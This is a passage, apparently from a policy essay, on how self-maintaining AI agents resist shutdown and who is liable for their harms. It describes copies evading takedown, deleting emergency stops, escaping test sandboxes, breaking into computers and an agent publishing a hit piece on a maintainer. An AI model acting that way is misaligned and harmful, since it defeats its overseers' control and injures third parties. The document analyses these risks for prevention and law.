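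The transcription agent starts in the second row. If it spreads to ten firms, it moves to the third row. Suppose it has ten copies at each firm, and the family grows by about 2% a day, as in the earlier example. All ten firms are asked to remove their copies. Nine do so on the same day, but the tenth ignores the request. The ten remaining copies have an 11% chance of dying out, and at the average growth rate they would take about 115 days to become 100 again. If only five firms had cooperated, the family would be back to 100 in about 35 days.

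With a full wallet, the agent could recover much faster, because it could rent 90 new servers within a day. The hosting firms would therefore do best to act at the same time as whoever can freeze or empty the wallet.

### Resistance by degree

Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how strongly an agent's infrastructure helps it resist intervention. They divide an agent's surroundings into six layers: cables and data centres, internet protocols, the blockchain, the decentralised market for computing, the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the agent itself.

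An agent is harder to stop if it runs on many machines in many countries, because no single machine owner can do much to stop it. It is also harder to stop if it alone holds its keys, if changing the network's rules requires wide agreement, or if nobody can edit its code after deployment. An agent with money can also use it to replace whatever it loses.

An agent can also be hard to overrule in just one respect. Freysa, an experimental agent, guarded a pot of prize money and controlled nothing else. People tried to talk it into handing the money over, and nobody could reverse its decisions except by persuading it.

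Hu and Rong acknowledge that an agent remains vulnerable to a failure at any layer. Many agents are therefore easier to stop than their blockchain or sealed processor would suggest. In practice, stopping an agent is about as hard as disabling the weakest thing it needs and can't replace. A transcription agent on a sealed processor, for example, would still get all its orders through one freelance site.

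They also argue that legal orders lose their force on such networks, because the people who could receive one can't comply. The owner of a machine can't see what is running inside the TEE, so can't identify the offending agent. But the owner can still turn the machine off, so an order that names a particular machine would work. Someone would first have to find out which machine to name, and do so again if the network restarted the agent elsewhere.

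Under Hu and Rong's definition of sovereignty, no single party can stop an agent, but several acting together still might. They suggest that people could take advantage of the agent's economic dependence on token buyers, computing providers and blockchain networks. If enough of these refused to deal with it, the agent would run out of money without anyone changing its code.

### Earlier programs that seemed unstoppable

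John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* features a "tapeworm" program that nobody can kill without demolishing the network. Shoch and Hupp took the idea from the novel and built harmless versions at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Their 1982 paper, *The "Worm" Programs*, describes how these spread across idle office computers and replaced any copy that failed.

One night, researchers left a small worm running, and by morning it had crashed dozens of machines. Whenever someone restarted one, the worm took it over and crashed it again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a special message that told every copy to quit. It stopped the worm, but about 100 crashed computers remained around the building. The researchers then wrote a "worm watcher", which could restrict or shut down any worm that grew too large, and their later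 worms ran for weeks without trouble.

The Morris worm had no emergency stop. Its author, a student, released it on the evening of 2 November 1988, and it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Programmers at Berkeley had an interim defence by five the next morning, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm* (1989). By nine that evening, others at Purdue University had found a simpler one. University experts cleared the worm from most sites within two days. An informal circle of people who knew each other did most of this work. Sites that had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves slowed them down, because those sites couldn't receive the fix. Some were still offline three weeks later.

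Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was much harder to deal with. It assembled one of the largest botnets ever seen. Each infected machine calculated a list of domain names every day and checked them for new instructions. Defenders worked out how the names were calculated, so they could block or register them before the botnet's author did, but the author needed only one missed name to reach some of the machines. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) reports that the work involved 50,000 new names a day, 110 registry operators and a working group of more than 300 organisations. SecurityWeek adds that local laws in some countries made the blocking harder.

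The Conficker Working Group (2010) says its biggest success was keeping the author from gaining control of the botnet. ICANN (2010), which coordinates internet names, describes nearly a year of containment, and the blocking continued after that.

But blocking the domain names didn't clean the infected machines. In *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found nearly a million machines still infected six years after defenders had taken over the names they contacted. The attackers had abandoned the botnet by then, and some internet providers may have decided that cleaning it up wasn't worth the effort. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

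The leftover machines were still a danger because they attracted other malware. The Register (2015) reports that about 284,000 of them, more than a quarter, also carried GameOver Zeus, a botnet for stealing bank logins that investigators had taken down in 2014. Its machines passed orders to one another, so the investigators couldn't stop it by seizing one central server and had to redirect the machines to servers they controlled. That cut off the criminals, but many owners never removed the program.

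Programs that run on a blockchain are the hardest to stop. In 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, and nobody could recall the contract. Hu and Fangting note that halting it took a contested hard fork of the entire network. In a hard fork, the people who run the network's computers switch to software with new rules, which in this case moved the money back. Those who objected kept the old ledger running. People can therefore override even a blockchain if enough of them agree, but many of Ethereum's users had money in The DAO, and hardly anyone would split the network over one transcription agent.

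### How an adaptive agent would differ

The defence against Conficker worked by cutting infected machines off from the worm's author. A self-maintaining agent doesn't wait for orders, so it would keep working after being cut off. Its copies also wouldn't need a fixed formula to find each other. If defenders blocked one meeting place, the copies could try a comment section or a shared document, though they would need some way to agree on it.

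Software fixes, which stopped the Morris worm, would also help less against an agent that can look up new flaws, as Guan and colleagues' worm did. An emergency stop like the one at Xerox might not last either, because an agent that can rewrite its scaffold might delete the stop, perhaps during routine cleanup.

An AI agent needs far more computing power than an ordinary bot, which makes it easier to find. A bot that sends spam uses so little of a computer's capacity that the owner may not notice it for years. Even the small Qwen model in Palisade Research's tests occupies a processor that costs about $13,000 a year to rent, which gives the owner a good reason to investigate, and larger models are easier to notice.

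If many weak machines share a model that runs on a few powerful ones, as in Guan and colleagues' worm, defenders can start by disconnecting the powerful machines. Every weaker machine that depends on one of these then has to find another or stop working. Defenders can also trace the prompts and replies from a weak machine to a powerful one, or the other way, even if they can't read them.

Heavy computing is much less suspicious in a data centre, where thousands of customers rent the same processors for ordinary work. There, the agent's payments may reveal more. Most blockchains are public, so anyone who knows the transcription agent's wallet address can see where its money goes. If it pays a hosting firm directly, investigators can see which firm to call. The agent could use a coin designed to hide payments, but then it would have to find customers and hosts that accept it.

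An agent can avoid most of these traces by going dormant, though it then does nothing until someone or something restarts it. So even if defenders can't delete every copy, they can make it hard for any copy to run for long.

### RAND's study of last-resort measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do about an AI so capable and widespread that ordinary takedowns would fail. The hypothetical AI threatens humanity, has some control over important physical systems and can survive without human maintenance. Vermeer considers only measures that could work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help, which excludes cutting the power to particular data centres.

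The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, sending out electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics. One warhead produces a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads, with pauses between explosions for the atmosphere to recover.

Even then, the computers might survive the electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, and people would need electricity to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met, and suggests cutting off power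 to specific targets instead.

Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, and Vermeer examines three ways to try it.

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop announcing which addresses they can reach. Most of the internet would become unreachable, but the United States would need control of nearly all of these operators at the same time, and most are probably based abroad.
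- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses, and nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States. Many networks keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI could skip names altogether and use the numbers.
- **Cables and exchanges.** More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

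All three would badly disrupt hospitals, banks and public safety. At best, they would contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to hunt for it without the internet.

Disconnecting part of a network could also increase the number of copies of an agent. Shoch and Hupp describe this problem with the Xerox worms. If someone disconnected part of the network for a while, each half of a worm would treat the other as dead and start replacements. Similarly, a shutdown might split an agent that maintains ten copies into two groups of five. If both groups have spare machines, each will grow back to ten, and there will be 20 copies when the connection returns.

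Vermeer's last option is to fight the AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the AI needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. These tools could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scavenge for computing power. But tight control may leave the tools too weak to win, and giving them more freedom risks losing control of them too. An emergency stop like Xerox's could shut them down afterwards, unless the rogue AI found it and used it first.

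Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other options, but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the existing measures is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning with other countries before a crisis. This is convincing for the AI he imagines, which is far more capable than any agent known to have operated outside human control. We can infer little from it about an agent with 100 copies on rented servers, because Vermeer leaves out the local measures that would work against such an agent.

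### Emergency response

Local measures work only if someone recognises the problem in time. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, published in October 2025, describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. It reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. In the second round, set about a week later, RAND told the players that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, with no known motive.

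The week's delay turned out to be realistic. After Hugging Face shut out the attacking agents in July 2026, OpenAI took a week to establish that they were its own. During that week, Hugging Face could only protect its own systems. OpenAI could have stopped the agents, but it didn't know what they had done.

Control can be divided in other cases too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguishes three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share rules, or agents operate on public infrastructure where nobody is in charge. As agents move towards the open internet, the organisation that deployed them has fewer useful controls, and more depends on shared bodies and collective action. For example, the transcription agent's programmer can stop the copy on her own server, but if another copy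 rents a server from a firm that ignores her emails, she cannot stop it without the password.

Qu and colleagues propose that cloud providers watch for unusual patterns of automated purchasing. A single agent that rents one server looks like any other customer. A family of copies is easier to spot, because the copies open similar accounts, install the same scaffold and perhaps pay from related wallets. But if the copies are spread across several providers, each provider sees only part of the pattern, so the providers would have to share information. They would also need to avoid shutting down legitimate customers, since many businesses use software to rent servers automatically. Checking that a person is behind each account would help, but it would make renting a server somewhat less private and convenient.

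Qu and colleagues think central control of this kind can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't eliminate them, and that even a few could do disproportionate harm. That is possible, but making them rarer still helps, because a small family of agents is much more likely to die out and has less computing power to do damage with.

Speed matters because agents can keep multiplying while responders organise. After the Morris worm and another break-in that month, the US defence research agency set up an emergency team to coordinate responses, instead of relying on experts who happened to know each other. A comparable team for AI agents would need contacts at hosting firms, model providers and currency issuers before an incident. If it took a year to bring them together, a family of agents that doubled every 35 days would have grown more than 1,000-fold.

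## Who answers for the harm an agent does

Stopping an agent doesn't help the people it has already harmed. They need somebody to pay for the damage, and sometimes they also want somebody punished. Both are harder when nobody can find the person responsible, which Hu and Rong call the accountability gap. They also describe an incapacitation gap, where that person can't stop the agent, so it can keep doing harm.

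When there is an incapacitation gap, the person responsible for the agent can't obey an order to stop it, but a court can still make that person pay for the damage. If the transcription agent's programmer has locked herself out, for example, the court can take the cost from her bank account. When there is an accountability gap, there is no one to sue, so the victim may get nothing even if a hosting firm could shut the agent down in a minute. Hu and Rong treat either gap as enough to defeat any rule that works by telling a person what to do, which is roughly right about stopping an agent but too pessimistic about compensation.

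### Blame, compensation and guilt

"Answering for" harm can mean at least three things. A person is morally responsible if she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew and what she could have done. She has a duty to compensate if the law requires her to pay for the loss, whether or not she deserves blame. She is criminally guilty if the state may punish her, and for most serious crimes prosecutors must prove something about what she intended or knew.

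Being liable for harm is different from being guilty of wrongdoing. For example, a zoo may have to pay for injuries caused by a tiger that escaped in a freak accident, even if nobody there did anything wrong, while a man who tries to poison his neighbour and fails is guilty of a crime even though there is no loss to repay.

Philosophers have discussed a "responsibility gap" since 2004, when Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can predict or control a learning machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does. Hu and Rong point out that this older problem always involves a person, and the difficulty is whether to blame that person. The accountability gap they describe is worse because no person is involved. But a victim can still be compensated despite a responsibility gap, since the duty to compensate doesn't always require blame.

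### One loss, five histories

Suppose the transcription agent runs short of money and breaks into a home computer with a good graphics card to run its model for free. It deletes ten years of family films to make room for the model's weights, and the computer's owner pays a recovery firm $8,000 to get the films back. The table lists five ways the agent could have started running.

| How the agent came to be running | Who could answer | Whether they can stop it |
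|---|---|---|
| Its programmer runs it carelessly | The programmer | Yes |
| It escaped from a developer's test | The developer | Yes, unless it has moved to other machines |
| Its programmer released it and gave up the keys | The programmer, if anyone can trace the release to her | No |
| Its programmer died | Her estate | Only if her heirs find the password or the host |
| Nobody knows where it came from | Nobody | Only hosts and other outsiders can |

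The film hobbyist could try three kinds of claim. In negligence, he must show that somebody owed him reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused his loss. In product liability, he must show that a defective product caused the loss, but he usually doesn't have to show that its maker was careless. The third kind also doesn't depend on carelessness. It applies strict liability to people who keep wild animals or carry out a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and they must pay for the resulting harm however careful they were.

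The details vary by country, but all three claims are harder to win when the harm isn't physical. American strict liability for dangerous activities mostly covers physical harm, and courts disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property. The hobbyist would have a much easier case if the agent had physically damaged his computer.

The *EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) will soon extend no-fault liability to software. Victims can claim for lost data if they did not use it for work, so the hobbyist's films would count. They can also claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Companies can't claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

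Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. A directive doesn't bind private companies directly, so victims in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law for a while.

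### The careless operator

The programmer is easiest to hold liable while she still runs the agent. Suppose she told it to cut its computing costs and then stopped reading its logs. A careful operator would have limited which machines it could connect to, or at least looked at what it was doing. If she did neither, the hobbyist has a good negligence claim. If she took sensible precautions and the agent got round them in a way nobody had seen before, his claim probably fails.

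A product liability claim against her is weaker because she sells transcripts and has never supplied the agent to anyone. He could sue the maker of the model or the scaffold, but he would have to show that the product was defective, and the maker would blame her instructions. Strict liability for dangerous activities is also unlikely, because running an agent to type up interviews is now ordinary.

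Animal law fits a little better. In many American states, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite only if she knew, or should have known, that the dog was dangerous. Under a similar rule, once the programmer learned that her agent had broken into a computer, she would be liable for any later harm it did, however careful she had been. No court is known to have applied animal law to an AI agent, so a legislature would probably have to adopt the rule.

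An operator has already used the defence that the agent acted alone. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of the operator coming forward anonymously.

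The operator called the agent a social experiment and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Most of their messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

This is a fair defence against the charge that the operator meant to defame Shambaugh. But it comes close to admitting negligence, because it shows that the operator repeatedly refused the agent's requests for supervision. The operator also left the agent running for six days after the attack. American defamation law can treat someone as the publisher of a defamatory statement if they know it is on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. The same reasoning could apply to a blog.

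The agent's instructions included the line "Don't stand down" and described it as a "scientific programming God", but they contained no order to attack anyone. The operator said they didn't know when some of the lines had appeared. The agent was invited to rewrite its instructions, so it may have written those lines itself. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator directed the attack, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. Whether the operator directed the agent matters a lot for blame but less than it seems for compensation, since the operator could be liable either way.

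Shambaugh's bigger obstacle would be finding someone to sue. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database lists the deployer as unknown. Shambaugh found a few clues to the operator's location but didn't publish them because he didn't want a witch hunt. The case had an accountability gap but no incapacitation gap, because the operator could have stopped the agent at any time.

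### The developer whose test agent escaped

Now suppose a large developer was testing the agent with an experimental model when the agent got out of the sandbox and into the hobbyist's computer. The developer is easy to find and has money, but the hobbyist would still have to show that the developer was careless, and most of the evidence would be on the developer's servers.

California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in suggests how such an argument would go. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, left off their safeguards, and missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. It also dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was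 OpenAI's own. On this view, the agents were equipment, and their choices don't excuse OpenAI.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a court accepts the figure of more than 80, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a later escape was a surprise.

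OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If every major lab has the problem, that is some evidence that reasonable care couldn't have prevented it, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for sailing without working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The judge wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

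California's suit relies on a law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't claim negligence, and it isn't mainly about compensating victims. The state wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. Together, the defendants would owe $400,000 if the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million people the company had misled. No court has yet tested the allegations.

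Four days earlier, several nonprofits had sued five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists other alleged incidents, such as an agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. This suit also seeks court orders instead of compensation.

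A product liability claim against this developer fails because the experimental model was not on the market, so the developer had not supplied it to anyone as a product. The EU's stricter rules would cover the tested version that customers buy, but probably not the untested version, which is more likely to do damage. By contrast, Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI concerns ChatGPT, which the public uses, and includes two counts of product liability and two of negligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

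Strict liability for dangerous activities looks more promising here than in any of the other versions. Few organisations test hacking agents without safeguards, and the agents can do great damage if they get out. American courts also consider whether reasonable care could remove the danger, so the developer helps a negligence claim if it says that better sandboxes would have worked, and helps the case for strict liability if it says that no sandbox could have held the agent. The victim still has to persuade a court that deleted files count as the kind of harm the claim requires.

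### The releaser

Suppose instead that the programmer sealed the agent in a trusted execution environment, with no timer, and deliberately gave up her keys. She can't stop it, but in a negligence claim the careless act would be releasing it. She could argue that the agent decided on its own to break in, because courts sometimes excuse a careless person when someone else's deliberate act comes between the carelessness and the harm. But that someone else is normally a person who can be held legally responsible, which the agent can't be.

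Her better defence is that the release wasn't careless. If the agent had typed up interviews for two years without trouble, she might persuade a court that nobody could have expected it to start breaking into computers. Product liability depends on why she released it, because the EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. An art project might be exempt, but an agent with a coin for sale would not be.

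Under England's Animals Act 1971, someone who stops owning or possessing an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes the keeper, so releasing a dangerous animal doesn't end the keeper's liability for it. The act doesn't cover software, but the same rule applied to AI agents would prevent people from escaping liability for an agent by releasing it.

### What a releaser must have intended

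Criminal guilt is harder to establish. The best-known case is that of Robert Morris, the student who released the 1988 worm but didn't want to crash anyone's computer. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Morris* (1991), he designed the worm to check whether each machine already had a copy. In case defenders programmed their machines to falsely report that they did, he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven, which turned out to be far too often. When he realised this, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

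Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause the damage. The court held that they only had to prove he intended the unauthorised access. He had written the worm to exploit security holes and guess passwords, so that intent was easy to show. He got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Dealing with the worm had cost individual sites between $200 and more than $53,000. Kerr, writing on computer crime law, notes that another appeals court also refused to require an intent to damage in *United States v. Sablan* (1996).

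Congress has since rewritten the statute. As Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* shows, one clause now covers a person who knowingly transmits a program and thereby intentionally causes damage. Other clauses cover intentional unauthorised access that leads to damage, with lighter penalties if the person was not reckless in causing it. Someone who did what Morris did could still be guilty under those clauses.

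Unlike Morris, who built a program to break into computers, the transcription agent's releaser built hers to type up interviews. If she didn't intend it to enter anyone's machine, she lacks the intent that was enough to convict him, and she could face a bill for $8,000 without getting a criminal record. She would be in much more trouble if she had told the agent to find free computing wherever it could, or had seen it break in before and released it anyway.

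### Software that nobody controls

Cryptocurrency cases show how courts have dealt with people who give up control of software. In 2021, the founders of the trading platform bZx handed it over to the Ooki DAO, a group of token holders who made decisions by online vote. American regulators said the founders had presented the change as protection against regulation. The founders and their company settled for $250,000, and the regulators then sued the group itself.

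The judge allowed the regulators to deliver the legal papers through the website's help chat and discussion forum. In June 2023, after nobody had appeared to defend the group, he ruled that it was an association and could be held liable as a "person". He fined it $643,542 and ordered its website to be taken offline. In a separate case over a theft from bZx, another federal judge let victims argue that the token holders were partners, which could make each of them personally liable for the group's debts.

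A court can sometimes hold a loose group accountable by treating it as one defendant. This worked in the Ooki DAO case because people ran the organization by voting. A sealed transcription agent has no voters, and a default judgment against it would have no practical effect unless someone could seize its money.

Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, is a better example of an incapacitation gap. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the parts of the program nobody can alter are not property, because nobody can own or control them, and that the Treasury therefore had no power to sanction them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The people behind the program still faced criminal charges. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, who appealed, and in August 2025 a New York jury convicted his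 co-founder Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions.

Hu and Rong conclude from cases like this that punishment fails at all four of its traditional aims: retribution, deterrence, preventing further crimes and reform. Imprisoning Pertsev did not affect the running code, as they say, but it could still have discouraged other programmers from writing something similar, and he could deserve punishment whether or not the code stopped. They also cite research showing that the sanctions sharply reduced the program's use, because the exchanges and other businesses it depended on obeyed them.

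### The dead owner and the unknown one

If the programmer has died, her estate can owe money for her carelessness. English law allows a claim even when the damage comes after the death, as long as she could have been liable had she lived. The hobbyist would argue that the programmer should have set a timer or told somebody about the agent. Either is a reasonable precaution for someone who knows that only she has the password.

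But he may be too late. In California, people generally have one year from a death to sue over the dead person's liabilities, including ones that have not yet fallen due. If the agent breaks in eighteen months after the death, the claim may have expired before the loss happened. Elsewhere, the heirs may already have spent the inheritance. The agent's wallet could hold $27,000, enough to pay the hobbyist three times over, but nobody can withdraw it without the key.

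Product liability is still a weak basis for a claim, as it was during her life, because she never supplied the agent to anyone. Strict liability under a rule like the one in the Animals Act might attach to the estate until somebody else took charge. That could make her sister reluctant to look for the password. If her sister found it and left the agent running, she could be negligent herself. The law should therefore probably protect an heir who finds an agent and promptly shuts it down.

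All three claims need a defendant, so they fail at the first step if the agent's origin is unknown. A victim can sometimes sue first and identify people later. California's complaint against OpenAI names "Does 1–100" as well as the company, which leaves room to add others. The hobbyist could ask a court to make the hosting firm hand over its payment records, and a public blockchain might show who first put money in the wallet. Hu and Rong mention that courts have delivered legal papers to unknown people by sending a token to their wallets, though this doesn't identify them.

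Under the EU directive, a shop that can't name a product's manufacturer or another responsible supplier may have to pay in their place. But no shop sells a wandering agent, and the freelance site sold only its transcripts. The directive also lets countries set up funds for victims who can't get compensation from anyone, but doesn't require them to. Without such a fund, the hobbyist has to rely on his own insurance.

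### An agent that hires people

The legal scholar Krook raises the case of an agent that hires unwitting people to commit a crime. For example, an agent might pay one person to photograph a warehouse, another to collect a key and a third to drive a van to an address. Each thinks the job is ordinary, so none of them is guilty of the burglary they carry out together.

The law has long held that someone who gets an unwitting postman to deliver poison is as guilty as if she had delivered it herself, because the postman is only her instrument. When an AI agent gives the orders, current law does not treat it as someone who can commit a crime, so prosecutors would look for a person behind it. If its operator told it to burgle the warehouse, she is guilty, and both the agent and the people it hired were her instruments. If she only told it to earn money, she didn't intend a burglary. She may have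 been reckless, but recklessness isn't enough for burglary, so perhaps nobody is guilty of it.

Qu and colleagues think this kind of hiring is plausible because the platform RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks. They imagine an agent that recruits couriers to sell drugs, and compare it to the program in the novel *Daemon*, which arranges murders after its creator's death. That creator planned the murders, so he would be guilty if he were alive. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent's creator did not plan the harm.

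The warehouse's owner could still have a negligence claim against the operator for the stolen goods. Even if nobody intended a burglary, it is enough that the operator should have foreseen that an agent with money and no supervision might arrange something illegal. The hired people could also be witnesses, since they know how they were paid. Any of them who starts to suspect what the job is for may become guilty by carrying on.

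### The case for making releasers pay

In most of these versions, a claim fails because the victim can't show exactly what somebody did wrong, or because nobody is left to sue. A simpler rule would hold whoever knowingly gives up control of an agent responsible for what it does afterwards.

1. When a person starts an agent, she can keep some way of stopping it, and this usually costs her little.
2. Giving that up makes the agent more dangerous to other people, who can't protect themselves as cheaply.
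3. She knows this, and does it for reasons of her own, such as money, art or her investors' trust.
4. It is unfair to make strangers bear the cost of a risk that she chose and they didn't.

Her later helplessness is then no excuse, because she caused it. Similarly, people hold a drunk driver responsible even if he couldn't brake in time, because he could have chosen not to drive.

In the narrow form of this argument, the releaser pays only for harm she could have prevented by keeping control. The hobbyist gets nothing if the agent deleted the films at three in the morning, minutes after breaking in, because even an attentive operator would have been asleep. In the wide form, she pays for all the harm the agent does. The wide form seems better for compensation, because a victim can rarely prove what an operator would have noticed, and a releaser who seals her agent has made the evidence harder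 to get. The narrow form is better for assigning blame. Neither is enough to establish criminal guilt, which should depend on what she knew the agent was likely to do.

The objection a releaser is most likely to make, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, gets weaker with every published incident. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. After the summer of 2026, it is hard to call a break-in by an agent short of resources unforeseeable. A recital in the EU directive similarly keeps manufacturers liable when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The directive offers them a defence if the science of the time couldn't have discovered the defect, though Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow this defence.

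The objection is stronger over long periods. Qu and colleagues warn that as an agent changes and produces offspring, its conduct becomes harder to trace to the person who started it. It would be harsh to hold a releaser responsible for what a copy of a copy does thirty years later with a different model. A time limit would help, and the EU directive already ends most product claims after ten years, but that is a very long time for an AI agent, so the limit would do little to protect releasers.

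**Too many people contributed.** In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong describe responsibility spreading across designers, providers of computing, the people who govern a blockchain and those who buy an agent's tokens. In many places, the law already lets a victim of shared harm recover the whole sum from any one of those legally responsible, who can then claim a share from the others. That protects victims, but it could ruin someone who contributed very little. A rule about giving up control is less harsh on minor contributors because liability starts with the person who made the agent unstoppable. Qu and colleagues would also keep liable those who materially enable an agent or profit from it, especially if required safeguards are missing. That might reasonably include a hosting firm that ignores several warnings and keeps taking the rent.

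**Open-weight developers give up control too.** The most difficult objection is that a company can never recall a model it has published, so the argument might seem to make the company pay for every agent anybody builds with it. The best answer borrows from the animal rule. A breeder who sells a dog doesn't usually pay when the new owner lets it bite. Similarly, a published model does nothing until somebody puts it to work, and that person becomes its keeper.

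If a developer's own tests show that a model readily breaks into computers and copies itself, publishing it without precautions could still be negligent, just as a breeder could be negligent in giving a vicious dog to a child. If nobody can find an agent's operator, the model's developer may be the only party a victim can identify that has money to pay a claim. But companies that give models away earn nothing from each copy to cover such claims. If they had to pay for all the harm, many would stop publishing models, which would also deprive the great majority of users, who harm nobody.

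**Liability may not deter releasers who don't care about legal risk or can't pay.** Qu and colleagues point out that people who act out of ideology, curiosity or malice may not care about legal risk, particularly if releasing an agent is cheap and anonymous. Others would care but have too little to lose. Suppose a releaser owns $50,000 and her agent has a 5% chance of doing $2 million of damage. The average damage is $100,000, but she can't pay more than she owns, so she would pay only $2,500 on average. If investigators trace one releaser in four, that falls to $625, and she would come out ahead on average by releasing the agent for a fee of $1,000.

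This doesn't make the rule unfair, and it would still work on companies and on people with something to lose. But a rule that applies only after the harm leaves some victims uncompensated and fails to deter some people from releasing agents. To cover those cases, governments would have to act before the release, for example by requiring insurance, or make sure that victims can be compensated from the agent's own money.

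## Whether to ban, register or legally recognise ownerless agents

A government that wants to act before an agent does harm has three broad choices. It can forbid people to release ownerless agents. It can let such agents operate as long as each has a traceable identity. Or it can give them a limited legal status, so that a victim can sue the agent itself and collect damages from the money it holds.

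### The case for a ban

In February 2025, 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, four of the company's researchers argued for a ban. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, reason roughly like this:

1. The more control a person hands to an agent, the more ways it can do harm.
2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits can override the people who set them.
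3. Such an agent has no clear benefit that a partly supervised one lacks.
4. So nobody should develop one.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues considered how 14 values, such as accuracy and privacy, are affected as an agent gains autonomy. Some results were mixed, because a more autonomous agent can also be more helpful. For privacy, safety and security, they concluded that more autonomy means more risk. They took no measurements, but the break-in at their own company has since provided some evidence. They also describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported over 2,000 Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

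The second premise relies on a definition that doesn't fit ownerless agents well. On Mitchell and colleagues' five-level scale, an agent is fully autonomous if it creates and runs new code. Coding agents now do this routinely, and their users can stop them. A transcription agent with a fixed set of tools would rank one level lower, even if its programmer had given up the ability to stop it. Their closing recommendation that people keep the ability to say "no" to an agent fits better. A ban on giving up that ability would still allow coding agents, but it would cover someone who releases an agent and destroys the keys.

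Mitchell and colleagues argue that people could pursue the possible benefits of fully autonomous AI, such as help in solving hunger and climate change, while keeping some control. The third premise is harder to defend in the case of an investor who trusts a fund only because no human can raid it. But sharing the keys among a group would give most of the same protection, and the investor's confidence does not benefit the strangers who bear the risk.

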